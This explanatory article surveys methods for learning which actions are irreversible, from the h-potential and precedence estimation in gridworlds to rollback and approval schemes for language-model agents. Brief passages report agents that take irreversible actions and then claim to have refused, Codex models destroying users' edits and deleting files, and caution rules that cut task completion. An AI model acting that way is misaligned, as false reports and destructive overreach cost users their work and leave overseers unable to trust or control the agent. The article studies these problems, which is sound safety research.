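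An experiment with tomato plants, inspired by an environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, illustrates the unavoidable penalty. Each of 49 cells contains a plant, and the agent waters the plant it stands on, restoring its moisture to 100%. Every other plant loses two percentage points of moisture per step and dies permanently if it reaches zero. Rahaman and colleagues found that $h$ rose as the plants dried and fell when the agent watered one, by an amount that correlated strongly with the moisture gained.

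While all the plants are alive, 48 of them lose two points each at every step, or 96 points in total. Watering one plant restores at most 100 points, so the total moisture rises only if that plant had less than 4% left. If $h$ followed total moisture, the clipped penalty would apply at almost every step, however well the agent looked after the plants.

In this experiment, Rahaman and colleagues subtracted a running average of $\eta$ to build a reward for watering, not a safety penalty. The average is a rough baseline because it estimates how much $h$ usually rises in a step. It could probably remove the effect of steady drying or a ticking clock from a safety penalty too, but it could not remove the effect of a one-off event that the agent did not cause.

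The sushi example described earlier contains such an event. Krakovna and colleagues built it as a variant of the conveyor belt, with a dish of sushi in place of the vase. A person eats the sushi at the end of the belt, and it would be wrong to prevent this irreversible change.

Better training would not help. In DeepMind's code, the vase variant and the basic sushi variant have the same map and the same rules of movement. In both, the object changes permanently at the end of the belt, and only the hidden score records whether this is bad (−50 for the broken vase) or good (+50 for the eaten sushi). The network learns from states alone, so it would learn the same $h$ for both, apart from random differences between training runs. A penalty based only on that $h$ therefore cannot discourage the agent from letting the vase break without also discouraging it from letting the sushi be eaten.

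Another version of the environment adds a goal worth 50 points, which the agent can reach in the same number of steps whether or not it takes the sushi off the belt. Even a small penalty could therefore lead the agent to take it. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent using relative reachability with the starting state as the baseline took the sushi and scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. With either inaction baseline, relative reachability scored close to 1. The unclipped penalty on $h$ involves a comparison similar to the one with the starting state, because its total depends only on the first and last states.

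These results suggest that $h$ is preferable when the agent is the only source of irreversible change, as in the room with vases, because a baseline adds little there and $h$ does not need a simulator. If people or natural processes also change the environment, the designer needs some way to separate their effects from the agent's, which $h$ does not provide.

### Reversible harms and skilled repairs

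Irreversibility is also an imperfect guide to harm even when the agent causes every change. A robot that parks in front of a fire exit can leave as easily as it came, so $\eta$ is zero, but anyone who needs the exit in the meantime may be in danger. Discounted relative reachability penalizes some reversible changes because returning to the earlier state takes time. With the h-potential, the designer would have to penalize such harms in the task reward.

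The random reference policy causes the opposite error, which is to penalize harmless changes. A robot that moves a book from a shelf to a table can easily put it back, but random movements would almost never do so. The potential would therefore rise, and the agent would be penalized. *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), a later paper on learning which actions are reversible, distinguishes reversibility under a fixed policy from reversibility under the best available policy. The best policy is at least as likely as a random one to undo any given change, so judging by random behaviour can make a change look harder to undo than it is.

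A skilled agent can also safely take a route where a mistake would be irreversible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests learning agents near a trap that pulls them in. When the pull was stronger than the agent's maximum force, learned reset policies could not get the agent out. Yet one agent that fell into the trap while exploring later learned to build up enough momentum to cross it without being caught. A potential trained on random movements would probably rise when the agent entered the trap, since random pushes would not get it out. The penalty would then discourage a skilled agent from crossing the trap, even if it could do so safely.

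## How the proposal was received and developed

According to the draft replies in *ICLR Rebuttals*, one ICLR 2020 reviewer found many of the proposal's ideas thought-provoking, and another found the proposal novel but the paper hard to understand without a background in physics. Rahaman and colleagues agreed with this complaint and promised to deal with the jargon where they could, but they defended the physics because they hoped it would inspire theoretical work. The reviewers also raised the exploration problem and asked for comparisons with a forward model, relative reachability and existing curiosity rewards. ICLR accepted the paper as a poster.

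The replies also contain a simpler account of the method. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches an expert and infers what reward the expert is pursuing. The h-potential comes from replacing the expert with a "dumb" agent that follows a random policy, and inferring what reward that policy maximizes. A random policy has no goals, so the inferred reward reflects only the tendencies of the environment.

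Another reviewer described the work as learning how reversible transitions are. Rahaman and colleagues agreed but added a qualification they called crucial, that the network's output for two states must be the difference between the same function's values at those states. The closest successor to their method dropped this restriction.

### Predicting which observation came first

Nathan Grinsztajn, Johan Ferret and colleagues, at Inria and Google Research, presented *There Is No Turning Back* at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2021. They named the h-potential as the work closest to theirs and wrote that it can detect irreversibility "to some extent". They mainly criticized its random policy for exploring poorly, so they wanted a measure that a program could learn while the agent was training.

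They began by defining the degree of reversibility of an action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\varphi(s,a) = \sup_\pi \Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the agent returns to } s \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a),$$

which is the probability of getting back under the best possible policy. Fixing the policy $\pi$ instead gives $\varphi_\pi(s,a)$. Both are hard to compute, so they turned to an easier question: which of two states usually comes first?

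The precedence estimator $\psi_\pi(s,s')$ is the probability that $s'$ comes after $s$, given that both occur in the same trajectory. Averaging over the states $s'$ that action $a$ can lead to gives the empirical reversibility,

$$\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\psi_\pi(s',s)\right].$$

If $a$ breaks a vase, a whole vase never follows a broken one, so $\bar\varphi_\pi$ is 0. If $a$ is a step across the room and the agent wanders back and forth, each position follows the other about half the time, so $\bar\varphi_\pi$ is about 1/2.

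Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that $\bar\varphi_\pi(s,a) \ge \varphi_\pi(s,a)/2$, so an action with an empirical reversibility of 0.1 has at most a 20% chance of being undone under that policy. But a high empirical reversibility does not guarantee that the agent can get back. Suppose an agent starts outside a room, has a one in ten chance of ever getting in, and never presses the button inside that would eject it. In every recording that contains both places, "inside" comes after "outside", so the empirical reversibility of pressing the button is 1, even though the agent's actual chance of getting back in is one in ten.

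A second result is that if $\pi$ takes every action in every state with probability greater than $\rho$, then an action that the best policy can undo within $K$ steps has an empirical reversibility of at least $\rho^K/2$. This guarantee weakens quickly as $K$ grows. In one Sokoban position from the paper, returning to the start after pushing a box against a wall takes at least 17 moves. With four equally likely moves, the bound is about 3 in 100 billion, far below any practical threshold. As with the h-potential, a low score can therefore still reflect a clumsy policy rather than an irreversible action.

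To train the estimator, the program picks two observations from a trajectory, no more than $w$ steps apart, and shuffles them. A neural network encodes each one, and a second network predicts their original order from the two encodings. Because this prediction need not be a difference of potentials, it can differ from $h$ on loops. In an environment that always runs from A to B to C and back to A, $h$ is constant. With a window of one step, A always comes before B in the training pairs, so the classifier rates the step from A to B as irreversible. With a window of two steps, B comes before A equally often, so the classifier rates the step as reversible. The window therefore affects how long the way back can be before the classifier rates a change as irreversible.

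### A penalty and a filter

Grinsztajn and colleagues used the estimator in two ways. Reversibility-aware exploration (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward when a transition looks too hard to reverse, so the agent can still take an irreversible step if the reward is large enough. Reversibility-aware control (RAC) rejects any action whose estimated reversibility is below a threshold and keeps sampling from the policy until one passes. RAC needs an additional network to predict reversibility from the current observation and a proposed action.

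The test closest to side effects is Turf, a small field with a goal. Grass turns brown permanently when the agent steps on it, but the agent can avoid this by taking a stone path. An agent trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, did not distinguish between grass and stone. With the RAE penalty, it learned to keep to the stones. With RAC and a threshold of 0.2, it learned more slowly but reached the goal without ever stepping on grass during training, in results averaged over 10 runs.

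The filter has an advantage over a penalty because it avoids damage during training, whereas an agent usually has to incur a penalty before learning to avoid the damage. But the filter's training data came from a random agent that was free to walk on the grass, so the damage happened earlier, while the data were being collected. That is harmless in a simulator, but collecting data this way around real vases could be expensive.

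On Cartpole, where a cart must balance a pole, Grinsztajn and colleagues removed the task reward and trained an agent on the RAE penalty alone, and it reached the maximum score of 200 steps. They then raised the limit to 50,000 steps and applied RAC to an agent choosing random actions. Its scores were "seemingly infinite", while two trained agents, DQN and M-DQN, reached at most 1,152 and 2,801. RAC had learned from random attempts that lasted about 20 steps on average. These results are impressive for so little data, but the task suits the method unusually well because the irreversible event, a falling pole, is also the failure the agent should avoid.

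In Sokoban, adding the penalty to an existing algorithm, IMPALA, produced an agent that consistently solved all 1,000 levels in the set and learned faster than IMPALA alone. The benefit here is more efficient exploration, since an agent that has wedged a box in a corner wastes the rest of the episode. The main experiments compare the method with ordinary agents, not with the h-potential or relative reachability, so they do not show which measure of irreversibility is best.

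Precedence estimation improves on the h-potential in two practical ways. Its output is a probability between 0 and 1, so a designer can set a threshold without first inspecting the arbitrary scale of a particular training run. It can also learn from the agent's own behaviour as that behaviour changes, but this carries a risk. If an agent always visits one place before another, the classifier may treat an ordinary habit as an irreversible change. To avoid such errors, Grinsztajn and colleagues relied on the agent continuing to learn and vary its actions, but both of their RAC experiments used recordings of a random policy, the practice they had criticized.

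The classifier shares other weaknesses with the original proposal. A visible clock would make the order of any two observations obvious, so every step would look irreversible. The classifier also can't distinguish harmful irreversible changes from harmless ones. Turf doesn't test this, because its only irreversible change is unwanted. On the conveyor belt, the classifier would treat the broken vase and the eaten sushi alike.

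### When the robot is already stuck

A robot that knocks an object off a table may need to recognize afterwards that it cannot continue. Shaik and Venkataraman, who built *REVERSAL-BENCH*, pointed out that a classifier of temporal order cannot detect this. Once the object is lying on the floor, successive observations are identical, so their order does not show whether the robot is stuck or has only paused. The h-potential has the same limitation, because $\eta$ is zero when nothing changes. This is a minor problem for a penalty, which can apply when the object falls, but a more serious one for a robot that has to decide whether to call for help.

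In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) used labels from a supervisor to train a classifier to predict whether an agent can still get back to where it started. Under their method, PAINT, the agent asks for a reset when the estimated probability that its current state is reversible falls below 0.5. It also receives a reward lower than any in the task for entering a state from which it cannot return.

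Only a few of the states in each recording need to be labeled. Once an agent is in an irreversible state, every later state is irreversible too, so each recording switches from reversible to irreversible at most once. A binary search finds the switch by asking about the middle state, then the middle of the remaining half, and so on. For a recording of 100,000 steps, 17 questions are enough. In a maze, Xie and colleagues needed about 3,260 labels to cover 200,000 states.

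They compared PAINT with RAE, after adding a similar rule for requesting resets to RAE. In two simulated manipulation tasks, PAINT needed 80 and 124 resets, roughly one per 25,000 steps, and RAE needed considerably more. The comparison favours PAINT somewhat, since it had 1,021 and 2,083 human labels in these tasks and RAE had none. Still, it suggests that a modest number of labels can help more than a large amount of unlabelled experience. In the maze, PAINT's classifier marked nearly everything off the route to the goal as irreversible, including places the agent could leave. This error happened to help by keeping the agent on the route.

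### Undoing moves instead of avoiding them

Sorstkins and colleagues objected that precedence estimation never undoes a bad move. They combined a reversibility penalty with rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state, and tested this method on two standard grid problems. In CliffWalking, the agent walks along a cliff edge, and if it falls, it loses 100 points and goes back to the start. In Taxi, the agent carries a passenger across a small grid and loses 10 points for an illegal pick-up or drop-off. The table gives averages over 100,000 episodes.

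| Agent | CliffWalking reward | Falls per episode | Taxi reward | Illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.21 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| Reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.38 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The reversibility penalty made both agents slightly worse. A likely reason is that an agent walking straight to its goal does not return to earlier squares, so it is penalized for making progress. The rollback helped, but the agent learned little from it. In Taxi, the full method used 111.5 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions the ordinary agent took. The published averages are consistent if each rolled-back move leaves the reward unchanged. The agent apparently kept making bad moves at the same rate, and the rollback removed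 the penalty for them.

Neither problem involves lasting damage, either. An agent that falls off the cliff can walk the route again, and an illegal drop-off leaves the taxi where it was. The results are therefore weak evidence about side effects. Rollback also requires an environment that can restore its previous state. Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledged that this can be difficult in real systems. It is impossible for a broken vase.

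### Irreversible actions by language-model agents

Actions are more often reversible in software, which makes rollback attractive for agents built on language models. *WebRollback* (2025) lets a browsing agent return to an earlier page through its URL, but this cannot reverse many real-world changes. *WebOperator* (2025) distinguishes actions that affect only temporary state from those that modify stored data, and it tests the route back in a parallel browser tab.

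Restoring a saved copy can itself cause damage. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) had an agent edit a file that someone else then changed. Restoring the original removed both the agent's edit and the other person's work. A method that merged the two sets of changes kept the later work when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and left overlapping changes for someone to resolve.

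An agent benefits from knowing beforehand which actions it can undo. Waiting for it to object may be too late, because some agents take an irreversible action and then claim to have refused, as *AgentAbstain* (2026) documents. Several recent methods classify actions by rule. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines four classes of actions: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those the agent can only compensate for at some cost, and those with no remedy.

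*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) turned similar distinctions into a score. An expert lists which tools reverse which others and what is lost in the reversal, such as a cancellation fee. Before the agent changes anything, the program looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the change, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and refuses the action if the score is below 0.8. On simulated airline tasks, this raised the average task reward by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of six models. Across all three domains, only 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain improved, and one model's reward on retail tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Task reward does not measure prevented harm, so these figures mainly show how much the caution interferes with completing tasks.

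Waghmare and Sufi instead assigned each of 536 tools to one of five classes and required human approval for the three classes hardest to undo. They replayed 2,158 recorded runs to see when their system would have required approval. In 29 runs where an attacker had succeeded and they could identify the harmful action, it would have done so every time, compared with 18 times for a simple rule based on whether a tool reads or writes. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have required approval 1,904 times, against 1,895 for the simple rule. All 11 additional catches came from treating web page reads as possible leaks, so they provide little evidence about the reversibility classes themselves. The classes are also debatable, since only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original ones when Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance.

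Developers of coding agents combine rules with a model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explained that the company's agent asked for approval before running commands or modifying files, and that users eventually stopped reading the requests carefully. Auto mode sends each tool call through a classifier intended to block irreversible or destructive actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that the mode was now the default on several plans. Rules that forbid an action or require approval take effect before the classifier does (Anthropic).

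Judgement of this kind can fail in physical settings. When Shaik and Venkataraman showed camera images from *REVERSAL-BENCH* to Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, and asked whether the robot could recover, its accuracy was close to chance. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal features did very well, so those features contained the information even though the model's prompted answers did not reflect it.

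OpenAI addressed one side effect through training. Its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's edits. During the training of GPT-5.3-Codex, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and OpenAI rewarded the model for leaving them in place. This method works only for damage the designer has thought of. In July 2026, the company responded to a later model's accidental deletions with new instructions, safer permission settings and further safeguards in the surrounding software, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* (2026).

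None of these methods learns irreversibility from the order of events, although Kang and colleagues cite precedence estimation as a parallel approach. Learning it this way would be awkward in software. Random tool calls on a live account could cause the damage the measure is meant to prevent, so the recordings would have to come from a copy. Timestamps and growing logs would reveal the order of events even when an agent's actions were reversible. The computer also doesn't record every consequence. If an agent posts a confidential message and deletes it a minute later, the channel looks as it did before, but the people who read the message still know what it said.
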